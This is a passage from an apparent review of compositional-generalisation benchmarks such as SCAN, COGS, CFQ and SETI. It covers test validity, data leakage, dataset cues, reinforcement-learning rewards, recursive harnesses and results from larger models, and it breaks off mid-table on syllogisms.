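Moisio and colleagues think this pattern comes from the datasets rather than from transformers themselves. COGS has 403 common nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase, so it provides far more evidence that nouns are interchangeable than that noun phrases are. When they varied the number of words and the number of constructions, both kinds of variety were associated with better generalisation, to about the same degree. If they are right, SETI's missing rules may be hard for a similar reason. SETI has 30 verbs but only four composition rules, so with one or two rules missing, a model has few others to learn from.

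A few examples of the missing combinations help a great deal in both lines of work. Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training data and tested the network on the rest.

| Different "jump" combinations added | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

Most of the models in SETI needed only one to four examples for a similar rise in accuracy, and were trained on each example three times. Lake and Baroni's network was trained on "jump" and its combinations in about 10,000 of its 100,000 training steps, or roughly 300 times for each of the 32 commands. Pretraining probably accounts for much of this difference, since T5-base needed no examples to handle "jump". The tasks also differ in how much a model has to learn from an example. One SETI example may be enough to shift a model towards the other label, while a SCAN network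 has to learn where to put JUMP in many sequences.

#### Where they differ

The most important difference is the form of the answer. A model that ignores half of a SETI problem can score 50%, 75% or even 100%, depending on which rows of the truth table are tested. In SCAN, a command that needs ten actions has about 60 million possible answers of that length, so a high score can't come from guessing or favouring one answer. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) notes this difference from binary-choice tests, but argues that SCAN still doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation.

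A version of CFQ with yes-or-no answers shows how much the form of the answer matters. In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021), the model judges whether a question and a query match. The wrong queries include mistakes that trained networks had made. According to the paper, without these plausible mistakes the task would be too easy and probably wouldn't require compositional generalisation. A yes-or-no test can therefore use the same material and withhold the same combinations as a demanding translation test, yet may not require a model to combine anything.

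Exact marking has the opposite drawback, because an answer with one wrong symbol scores the same as one that is completely wrong. A network that gets each symbol right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get 65% of 43-symbol answers right, 43% of 83-symbol answers and less than 1% of 480-symbol answers. In one of COGS's passive tests, an LSTM scored 48%, but 99.7% of its wrong answers had the right structure. It often wrote "inflate" for "bless", which is still a failure because "bless" was the word under test, but the network had clearly learned how passives work.

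The tests also withhold different things. By Kim and Linzen's distinction, SETI has no structural cases like those in COGS, since every composite premise has the form "Someone" plus a verb and a clause. Fu and Frank nevertheless present it as covering the full range of systematicity in inference. In its harder settings, SETI withholds the effect of combining two known answers. SCAN's "jump" test has no close equivalent, because the training data shows what "twice" and "thrice" do to other verbs. Lake and Baroni could therefore argue that the training data contained the rule and the network had failed to learn it in a general form. That argument does not apply to the harder version of SETI's Task 2, whose training data fits four different rules.

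COGS's structural cases are somewhere in between. The network is trained on phrases attached to objects and has to extend the pattern to subjects. Moisio and colleagues point out that all three of these cases fail Geiger and colleagues' standard of fairness, so low scores on them are open to some of the same objections as low scores on SETI, even though the task looks very different.

### Do the benchmarks rank models alike?

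If SCAN, COGS and similar tests measured a single ability, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this with six models: T5, BART, a transformer and two LSTMs trained from scratch, and a network designed for compositional tasks. They used 18 test sets drawn from SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, the last two being collections of human-written questions paired with database queries. Some of the test sets were in-distribution, included for comparison.

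Sun and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly each pair of test sets ranked the models. It is 1 if both tests put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The average was 0.22, which (leaving ties aside) means agreement on about 61% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Repeating the same test with different random seeds gave 0.76, or about 88%. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests reached 0.7, the study's threshold for high agreement.

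Agreement was low even between tests of the same kind of generalisation. Sun and colleagues compared tests of longer sequences from all four datasets and found an average τ of 0.16, and 0.01 between SCAN and COGS. Tests that shared a dataset agreed slightly more (0.38) than tests that shared a way of withholding examples (0.32). Tests written by people agreed best, at 0.54, compared with 0.22 for artificial ones. Some of the highest agreement was between an ordinary in-distribution test on GeoQuery and tests of new combinations on Spider, which suggests that general skill at writing queries accounted for much of the ranking.

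Six models are a small sample, and not all of the rankings are informative. On SCAN's "jump" test, T5 scored 95.0% and the other five scored between 0% and 0.4%, so the order of those five is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues found no link between how hard two tests were and how well they agreed, but the ranking on an individual test like this one can still be unreliable.

Training settings can change a ranking too. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the transformer without pretraining scored 56.1% on COGS, while BART scored 78.6%. With Csordás and colleagues' settings, a similar transformer scored 81% and would have ranked above BART.

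Methods designed for one benchmark may also fail on another. Furrer and colleagues tested a network, inspired by SCAN, that separates the meanings of words from the structure of the command. It scored 98.8% on SCAN's "jump" test, where a standard transformer scored 1.0%. But on CFQ's hardest combinations, it scored 7.1%, while the transformer scored 17.8%.

Sun and colleagues didn't include any inference tests, and only T5 and BART appear in both their study and SETI. ALBERT and RoBERTa, which did best in SETI's Task 1, can't write action sequences or logical forms without an added decoder. Model rankings also vary within SETI, where ALBERT and RoBERTa lost their lead in the harder version of Task 2.

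BART's ability to use a familiar word in a new combination varied widely between these tests, so it is risky to generalise from any one of them. It handled the new pairings of verbs and sentences in the easier version of SETI's Task 2 about as well as familiar ones, and it got 91% of COGS's lexical cases right. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, it learned SCAN's ordinary commands almost perfectly but scored 0.4% on the "jump" test.

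## What can make a test overstate or understate the ability?

A test overstates a model's ability to combine known parts if the model can pass without combining anything, for example because the supposedly new combinations appeared in its pretraining data. A test understates the ability if a model that can combine the parts fails for another reason, such as an awkward output format. Both problems are common, and experimenters have found ways to check for most of their causes.

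### Did the model already know the combinations?

COGS tests whether a network that has trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject can handle it as an object. That combination is new to a network trained from scratch, but T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, which almost certainly included "hedgehog" as an object. T5's score of about 83% on COGS (Orhan, 2021, *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*) may therefore come partly from memory.

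Kim, Linzen and Smolensky tested this in 2022 by replacing the withheld words with words new to T5. In one version, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that none occurred in T5's pretraining text. In the other, they added new entries to T5's vocabulary, each with its own new vector. They also wrote control sentences in which each new word kept its role from training. If the training data has "The bahufowu ate the cake", for example, the control might have "The bahufowu ate the donut". A model that fails on the control has trouble with the word itself, whatever its role.

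| Replacement for the withheld words | All new combinations | New combinations, lexical cases only | Control (familiar role) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original COGS) | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New vectors with random values | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New vectors near the average of existing ones | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that earlier studies had substantially overestimated T5, but the control suggests a more precise reading. With invented strings, T5 did at least as well when the words were in new roles as in familiar ones, so its loss of 14 to 19 points seems to come from the strangeness of the words, not from difficulty recombining them. With new vectors, T5 did much worse in new roles than in familiar ones. It had learned the training example for each word perfectly, and about 97% of its answers on the lexical cases contained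 at least one of the new words, so it could produce them but often used them wrongly.

The version with new vectors may understate the ability of pretrained models, however. A small T5 without pretraining scored 75% on it, while the fully pretrained version scored 28%. Pretraining may have made the network depend on a particular arrangement of vectors, which the new ones don't fit. A system that applied rules to symbols would do equally well whatever the vectors, so the result is evidence against T5 working that way. But it is a poor guide to how T5 would handle an unfamiliar word in ordinary text, because T5 would split the word into familiar pieces.

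Sun and colleagues repeated the replacement on other models and also found that accuracy dropped sharply for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining. But pretraining must also help in some way other than making the withheld words familiar, because Orhan found that pretraining only on non-English text, or even on program code, significantly improved scores on SCAN and COGS. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered them.

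SETI uses only ordinary English words, and Fu and Frank didn't test it with invented ones. In their later three-label study, invented words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on withheld composites by about seven points. Pretraining also exposes models less directly to inference tasks, because ordinary text rarely states whether one sentence follows from another.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, withhold no combinations from the model, which makes leaked combinations much less of a concern. They show it all 16 examples of a mapping from four-letter strings to 4 × 4 grids and ask for a program that reproduces them. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells, so a program that treats the letters separately needs only eight rules, while one that doesn't has to list all 16 cases. On a scale from 0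 to 100 that rewards compact, correct programs, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled a row, but less than 1 when each letter controlled four random cells, because it mostly listed the cases. The score therefore also depends on how easily a model spots a visual pattern.

### Does a new combination compute anything new?

A combination that is new in form can also have the same effect as one in the training data. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. One function, "filter", keeps only the vowels; another, "mode", returns the most frequent letter; and a third, "sort", puts the letters in alphabetical order.

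Applying filter, mode and sort to "banana" gives "aaa", then "a", then "a". Applying mode, sort and filter gives "a" at every step. Both sequences end with the same result for any string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. For "pepper", however, the first sequence gives "e", while the second gives nothing because filter removes "p", the most frequent letter.

Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences F and F′ equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. A model that has learned one of them can give the correct outputs for the other on those inputs without having learned what sort, filter or mode does. Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that a test combination should count as unseen only if it computes a function that no training combination computes.

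One experiment compared two ways of training models to apply a sequence of functions. Direct models learn only from the final output, while step-by-step models also learn to write out the result of each function in turn. In one dataset, the functions are six random codes that replace each letter with another, and no two sequences of codes have the same overall effect. Direct models learned the training sequences perfectly but scored 0% on unseen ones, at every length from two to six. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the length they had trained on.

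Missing information doesn't explain the 0%, because codes can be reversed, so the effects of some sequences determine the effects of others. For example, a learner can work out "A then D" by applying "A then B", undoing "C then B" and applying "C then D". The direct models evidently didn't learn anything like this.

When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that does nothing, the direct models also became nearly perfect. Moving this function within a sequence creates a new sequence with the same effect, so almost every test sequence had an equivalent in training. An experimenter who added the function only to make all sequences equally long could mistake the near-perfect results for excellent generalisation.

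Their other dataset uses six ordinary string functions, including sort, filter and mode, and in it they varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. The table gives the direct models' accuracy on sequences of six functions.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

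Accuracy is below 100% partly because some equivalences hold for only some strings. The models also often needed more than one equivalent of a sequence in training. With the letter codes and the do-nothing step, they needed four or five before they could handle another one.

The near-zero score depends on a loose definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if their outputs matched for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, then grouped sequences that were connected directly or through a chain of links. When they raised the threshold to 95%, direct models scored 84% on a split that was supposed to have no equivalents, because the stricter threshold missed many partial matches.

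The loose definition, however, allows two sequences to be in the same group without matching each other. Sequences in a group also tend to end with the same functions, so withholding a whole group may withhold a particular ending, which could contribute to the low score. The results with letter codes are easier to interpret because their test sequences were a random sample.

Writing out the steps doesn't remove the problem entirely. Step-by-step models often reached the right final answer on the string functions through wrong intermediate answers. On the letter codes, which had no equivalences, the final answer was right only when the steps were. Marking the steps as well as the answer would expose right answers reached through wrong steps.

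#### Where the parts appear

A model may have trained on every function but rarely seen one of them in the position where the test puts it. Pruthi and colleagues measure this difference in coverage by comparing how often each function *i* appears at each position *j* in the test and in training, then averaging over the *k* positions:

D = (1/k) × Σⱼ Σᵢ P_test(i at j) × ln[P_test(i at j) / P_train(i at j)]

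Suppose sort and filter each come first in half of the test sequences, but in training sort comes first in 90% of sequences and filter in 10%. Before averaging, the first position contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would contribute zero if the training and test shares matched. A similar measure compares how often each pair of functions appears side by side.

Accuracy fell steadily as the difference in positions grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. The step-by-step models also did well only at lengths close to the one they had trained on, largely because changing the length changes which functions appear where. So two tests made up entirely of unseen combinations can differ greatly in difficulty. Camposampiero and colleagues similarly point out that scores from some earlier image studies aren't comparable, because some tested pictures that shared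 all but one property with a training picture, while others tested pictures that shared only one.

#### A check on code

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, to predict the output of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The benchmark contains several solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function in different ways. They chose nine functions with six programs each. They put four of the six programs into the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of these functions, and kept the total number of examples constant.

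Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it didn't. The pattern remained after Pruthi and colleagues replaced the function names with random strings, so the model wasn't simply connecting names with answers. But solutions to the same problem may resemble each other in other ways, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole improvement.

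### How new is a new inference?

Neither Fu and Frank nor Yanaka and colleagues measured equivalence, but the truth table for their composites shows how much to expect. One can treat each verb as a function that takes the answer to the SICK step and returns the answer to the composite. A veridical verb returns the answer unchanged, and a non-veridical verb always returns "not entailed", so the 30 verbs represent only two functions. If "realise" has appeared with a SICK pair in training, "notice" with the same pair is a new combination of words, but it applies the same function to the same input.

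The answers overlap too. Three of the four rows have the answer "not entailed", so a model tested on one of them may have seen the same answer in the other two. Only row 1, where both steps hold, has the answer "entailed". But whenever SETI includes composites in training, it includes row 1, so these settings never test whether a model can work out an entailment from examples of the other three rows.

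A repeated answer helps a model less than an equivalent function does, since any test with two labels repeats answers constantly. In the harder version of Task 2, row 4 had already shown the right answer, and the models still scored about 50%. But repeated answers do make it hard to distinguish knowledge of the rule from a general bias towards "not entailed".

Rules that reverse an answer avoid much of this difficulty. If a pair of sentences is an entailment exactly when both or neither of two features is present, each answer occurs in two of the four combinations. A model that uses only one of the features scores 50%, compared with 75% under SETI's rule. Tests of monotonicity and negation have this form.

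### Cues in the wording

SETI's verb shortcut depends on the design of one dataset, but ordinary NLI data contains cues that affect many tests. The best known is word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training data in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in 261. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle those pairs by learning a separate cue for negation, which leaves only 128 examples that might teach it not to rely on overlap.

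HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which inferring entailment from word overlap gives the right answer half the time. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, answered "entailment" almost regardless of what the sentences meant. It got 0% on pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", so it was consistently following word overlap. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

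The same weakness appears in recent work with BERT-base. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 9.5% on the "not entailed" HANS pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but not as one unbroken run. A training method designed to find shortcuts and discourage the model from using them raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, though with a margin of ±18.9 points. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that larger models rely much less on overlap, and that longer training also leads models to stop relying on it. BERT's results on HANS therefore don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

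Matched examples guard against reliance on word overlap. In SETI, replacing "realises" with "hopes" can change the right answer without changing the overlap, so a model that used overlap alone would get one of the two wrong.

Negation words are another strong cue, because people asked to write a contradiction often add "not". *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the strongest signs of a contradiction for a model that saw only the hypothesis.

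Training a model without the premise is a useful check, because the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal whether it follows from the premise. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses got 72% of the answers right, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. A simple word-counting classifier got 64%. Both did even better on examples written by GPT-4, with 88% and 82%, so having a language model write the test sentences may make the labels easier to predict without the premise.

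*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, passes a check of this kind. Two models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 77% to 88% with the premise and 21% to 29% without it. The low scores suggest that the hypotheses contain few cues to the label, but they don't prove it. If the F1 score is an average over the three labels, a model that answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing would score even lower, whether or not the hypotheses contained cues.

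SETI's Task 1 is partly protected against models that answer from the hypothesis alone, because each hypothesis appears with all 30 verbs. A model may be able to guess from the hypothesis whether the SICK step holds, but it can't tell which verb was used. If half of the SICK steps hold, a model that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than one that always answers "not entailed".

### When a low score is misleading

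The training data may do too little to make a model learn the rule, as with SETI's missing rows and SCAN's "jump" test. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) shows that simple changes to the training data let standard networks solve tests like "jump" almost perfectly. The 1% accuracy that Lake and Baroni reported accurately measured what their network had learned from those examples, but it greatly understated what such networks could learn.

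#### Unlucky and lucky runs

A single fine-tuning run can also overstate or understate the ability. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. On new MultiNLI examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

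An experimenter with one run could have reported either that BERT can't tell who visited whom or that it often can, and the ordinary test score would not have shown which kind of run it was. If one run in ten behaves differently from the rest, even five runs, as in SETI, will include no such run about 59% of the time. The 50% on SETI's harder Task 2 is unlikely to be a result of having too few runs, because it held for all five runs of all six models.

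Results can vary even more when a network has only one training example of the tested word. Wu and colleagues suspect that the result then depends on when the example appears in training. They ran each experiment 20 times, but the 95% confidence interval for an LSTM's average accuracy on sentences like "Paula painted a cake" was still 52% to 86%.

#### Questionable answers

A test can understate a model's ability when its official labels are wrong. All 100 of McCoy, Min and Linzen's runs were marked wrong on the same 526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 test examples, but some of the official labels for these examples are doubtful. In one, the premise states that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty. The hypothesis adds "said the report", and the official label is "entailment" even though the premise mentions no report. SETI has a larger problem of this kind, because people disagree with its labels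 for verbs like "believe".

Merging labels can remove some disputes. If a judge helped an actor, it isn't clear whether "The actor helped the judge" is false or merely unsupported. HANS and SETI count both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not entailed", so the choice between them doesn't matter. People may still disagree about what counts as an entailment.

#### Output format

Irrelevant details of notation can lower a model's score when it has to write a formula, as the redundant symbols and position numbers in COGS did. On sentences like "The cake on the table burned", the networks' wrong answers always attached "on the table" to a position where such phrases had occurred in training.

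A reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper worried that researchers might keep changing the notation until the scores looked good. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider such changes legitimate as long as the new formulas mean exactly what the old ones did and no withheld combinations enter the training data. Inference tests mostly avoid the problem because the answer is a single label.

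### Questions to ask about a reported score

- What would a model score on the same test by always giving one answer, or by using only one part of the problem?
- Are there separate scores for each kind of combination, and for the single steps?
- Does any training example compute the same function as the test example?
- Do the parts appear in the same positions, and about as often, in training as in the test?
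- Does the result hold when invented words replace the withheld ones, and can the model use those words in familiar roles?
- How well does a model do without the premise, or on pairs where word overlap points to the wrong answer?
- Does anything in the training data favour the intended rule over its rivals?
- How many runs were there, and how far apart were the best and worst?
- Do people agree with the answer key, and does the marking accept every answer that means the same thing?

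## Do reinforcement learning, added structure or larger models close the gap?

Supervised fine-tuning, which produced most of the results so far, trains a model to reproduce the correct answer one piece of text at a time. The model's answer can combine its parts wrongly even when each piece looks plausible. Researchers have tried to improve on this by rewarding complete answers, adding a program that does some of the combining, and using larger models.

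### Rewarding complete answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and learns from the rewards they earn. Fu and Liu applied a form of it called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery. For each training example, the method has four steps:

1. Sample eight answers from the model.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
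4. Adjust the model's weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model keep the changes small.

Suppose two of the eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from their rewards. That may be one reason training was unstable when Fu and Liu used reinforcement learning from the start. They solved the problem by giving each model some supervised fine-tuning first.

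They compared a binary reward with a composite one. The binary reward is 1 if the model's answer exactly matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The composite reward gives partial credit for two things. The first, with a weight of 0.1, is the share of the required actions that appear anywhere in the model's answer. The second, with a weight of 0.2, is how well the pattern of repetition matches position by position, regardless of which actions are used. The table shows both rewards for the command "jump twice and turn left", for which the correct answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN.

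| Answer | Binary reward | Required actions present | Pattern matched | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUMP JUMP LTURN | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| WALK WALK LTURN | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| JUMP LTURN | 0 | 100% | 33% | 0.17 |
| LTURN LTURN JUMP | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

Under the published formula, the wrong answer in the last row receives the maximum composite reward, because one component doesn't measure order and the other doesn't distinguish between actions. The composite reward is therefore imperfect, but unlike the binary reward, it can score some wrong answers higher than others.

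Fu and Liu trained two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters). The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 11.88% | 18.49% | 23.44% | 18.41% | 22.68% | 21.81% |
| SCAN, "turn left" in longer commands | 69.03% | 71.52% | 70.74% | 78.06% | 79.13% | 78.76% |
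| COGS | 81.12% | 83.90% | 82.88% | 82.09% | 83.23% | 83.15% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.36% | 52.48% | 52.07% | 73.65% | 75.27% | 77.90% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.21% | 45.92% | 46.17% | 28.21% | 32.14% | 33.76% |
| CFQ, most different combinations | 81.10% | 83.08% | 83.90% | 78.72% | 80.50% | 80.78% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but most of the gains were small. The largest was Llama's on longer SCAN sequences, where accuracy nearly doubled but three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. Lake and Baroni's best network, trained from scratch, had scored 20.8% on that test. It reached 90.3% on "turn left", well above both pretrained models.

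Llama's 83.90% on COGS is weak evidence of progress on new sentence structures. A model that solved only the lexical cases would score 86% on the original test, and T5 had already reached 83% with ordinary fine-tuning. Fu and Liu list 3,000 test sentences, compared with 21,000 in the original, so the mix of cases may differ. Separate scores for lexical and structural cases would show where the gain came from.

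On CFQ, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning alone brought Llama 3.1 to 81.10%, about twice the 40.9% that Furrer and colleagues reported for the 11-billion-parameter T5 in 2020. Newer pretraining seems to have helped far more than reinforcement learning did. But Llama 3.1 came out more than four years after CFQ, so its pretraining text may have included parts of the dataset.

### A new ability, or a better first answer?

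Fu and Liu also let each model try every test item ten times and counted an item as solved if any answer was right. The table gives their results for Llama.

| Test and training | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences, supervised | 11.02% | 20.69% | 23.77% |
| SCAN, longer sequences, binary reward | 18.57% | 21.10% | 23.81% |
| SCAN, longer sequences, composite reward | 23.85% | 24.21% | 24.39% |
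| CFQ, third hard split, supervised | 77.90% | 82.21% | 83.28% |
| CFQ, third hard split, binary reward | 81.57% | 82.66% | 83.42% |
| CFQ, third hard split, composite reward | 83.42% | 83.53% | 83.61% |

Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage over supervised training when the model gets one try, but almost none when it gets ten. If it had taught Llama to carry out commands that were previously beyond it, the ten-try score should have risen too. The supervised model could already produce nearly as many of the right answers, but it often gave a wrong one first. Fu and Liu conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model ranks its possible answers. The two models may not have solved the same items, and ten tries can miss answers that a model gives only rarely, but the scores fit a reordering of outputs much better than a new ability to combine parts.

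The supervised models may have ranked wrong answers first because they copied common sequences from their training data. Fu and Liu counted how often each three-symbol sequence in the models' wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery occurred in the training outputs, leaving out sequences that belonged to the correct answer. The sequences from the supervised models' wrong answers were more common in the training outputs than those from models trained with rewards.

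On SCAN, all three versions reach only about 24% after ten tries, not far above the roughly 20% that a model could reach by extending familiar combinations alone. Fu and Liu don't report separate scores for familiar and missing combinations, but they report accuracy by length. Reinforcement learning helped most with sequences of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training limit of 22, and accuracy fell on longer sequences with every training method. With the composite reward, Llama matched the pattern of repetition at 92% of positions, but only 23% of its complete answers were correct.

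Reinforcement learning has more clearly extended what a model can do when the model writes out intermediate steps, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with long proofs.

### Letting a program do some of the combining

A harness is the software around a language model that decides what text the model receives at each call and what happens to its output. Many harnesses keep every earlier step in the model's input, so a long task eventually produces an input unlike anything in training. In their work on harnesses from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied a design called the Recursive Language Model, which works differently:

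1. The harness stores the long input as data in a programming environment, so that the main model sees only the parts it asks for.
2. The main model writes code that divides the data into pieces.
3. The code calls a language model on each piece, with a short question and no memory of the other calls.
4. The code collects the answers, and the main model uses them to decide what to do next.

To count how many of several thousand questions are about places, each call to the model might label a few questions while the code tallies the labels. With eight times as many questions, the program makes about eight times as many calls, but no single call gets harder. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as locally in-distribution, meaning that each is a familiar kind of problem even though the whole task is new.

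They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2025, on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the model trained on finding items in texts of up to 64,000 tokens and was tested on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens. With the recursive harness, performance on the long versions rose closely in step with performance on the short ones. Without a harness, the same model often learned the short versions better but improved less on the long ones.

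A simpler harness that ran code without making further model calls also generalised well when a short program could solve the task, such as following links through a graph. The extra calls mattered when the task required reading and judging many pieces of text.

These results show that the whole system generalises, not the network alone. Ordinary code repeats the steps and assembles the answers, and it does this equally well for 100 pieces or 10,000. Fodor and Pylyshyn never doubted that a symbolic system could be systematic. But the network has to work out how to divide the task and then write the program, which is more than it does in Vargas Guzmán and colleagues' hybrid system for syllogisms, where people supplied the prover.

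That skill transferred less reliably when Zhang and colleagues tried the trained harness on eight harder benchmarks that didn't directly share the structure of the training tasks. Qwen3-30B-A3B's average in the harness rose from 15.3 to 22.3, about level with the 22.6 it scored without any harness. The newer Qwen3.8-27B gained only 2.4 points from its starting score of 46.1 in the harness.

A second method raised Qwen3.8-27B's average to 58.5. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at separate samples of each benchmark and built artificial practice tasks that required dividing the work in the same way. Qwen3.8-27B then trained on successful solutions to these tasks. The improvement is substantial, but it is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar problems because the designers knew which benchmarks they were preparing for.

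Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this trained system could chain tasks it had mastered. They chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in random sequences of four, where solving one task unlocked the next. If chaining added no difficulty, the system should have completed at least 90% of the sequences (0.975⁴), especially as it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%, even with a program to help. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, while training the system to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

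### What have larger models done on inference tests?

No published study appears to have run SETI on a current frontier model. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the problem, such as verbs of belief, negation, syllogisms and long chains of deduction.

#### Verbs of belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested whether models can separate what a person believes from whether it is true. They gave ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". The right answer is always yes, but the models generally said so less often when X was false. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones with "believe" and 50 points lower with "vaguely remember", but 14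 points higher with "seriously doubt".

In many of their written explanations, the models checked whether X was true, although the question did not ask this. When instructed not to do this, the models became more accurate on false claims, rising from 48.3% to 80.7% averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models had the ability but confused two tasks. However, every correct answer is yes, so the instruction may also have made the models more likely to answer yes.

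This test shows a risk in running SETI on a large model, although it doesn't measure veridical inference, i.e. whether X follows from the report of the belief. A model that fact-checks "A kid is jumping into the water", or answers that it can't know whether this is true, might get the item wrong even if it understands "realise" and "hope".

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, found that both models and people were also biased towards attributing a mistaken belief to a character when the story used a non-veridical verb such as "think". "John thinks the book is in the box" can suggest that it isn't there. Yanaka and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, often accepted as true what someone merely believed. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore have trouble with SETI's disputed labels for verbs like "believe".

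#### Negation and replaced nouns

There is little recent evidence on monotonicity in large models. Hitomi Yanaka, who led the 2020 experiments with BERT, co-wrote *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026), which studies negation and mentions monotonicity as a possible extension. The study gave GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B ten solved examples and asked them to find the part of a new sentence that "not" affects. In "I do not call customer service often", that part is "call customer service often".

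Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when it had to write out the words affected by a negation and 69.8% when it had to put brackets around them. It scored 32.6% when it had to give only the last affected word, and zero when it had to mark every word with a 0 or a 1. Writing out the affected words already requires identifying the last one, so the low scores reflect trouble inferring or following the format from ten examples at least as much as trouble with negation.

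In a related test, a model must determine whether an adjective still applies when its noun is replaced with a more general one. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 12 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on such inferences. F1 scores ranged from 33% to 43%, and neither larger size nor training to follow instructions consistently improved them.

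Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33%. A model that always gives the same answer would get that score if the two labels are equally common, so these five may have done just that. Probes of the models' internal vectors did better than chance, but that doesn't show that the models used the information the probes detected. The largest models in the study had 14 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the results show little about the effect of much greater scale.

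#### Syllogisms

Large models have done best on syllogisms, which combine two premises into a conclusion. In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues reported that six of the 14 models they tested scored above 95%. They compared two kinds of syllogism, those in which logic and common sense agree and those in which they conflict, such as the valid argument that whales walk because all mammals walk and whales are mammals.

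| Model | Overall | Logic and common sense agree | They conflict |
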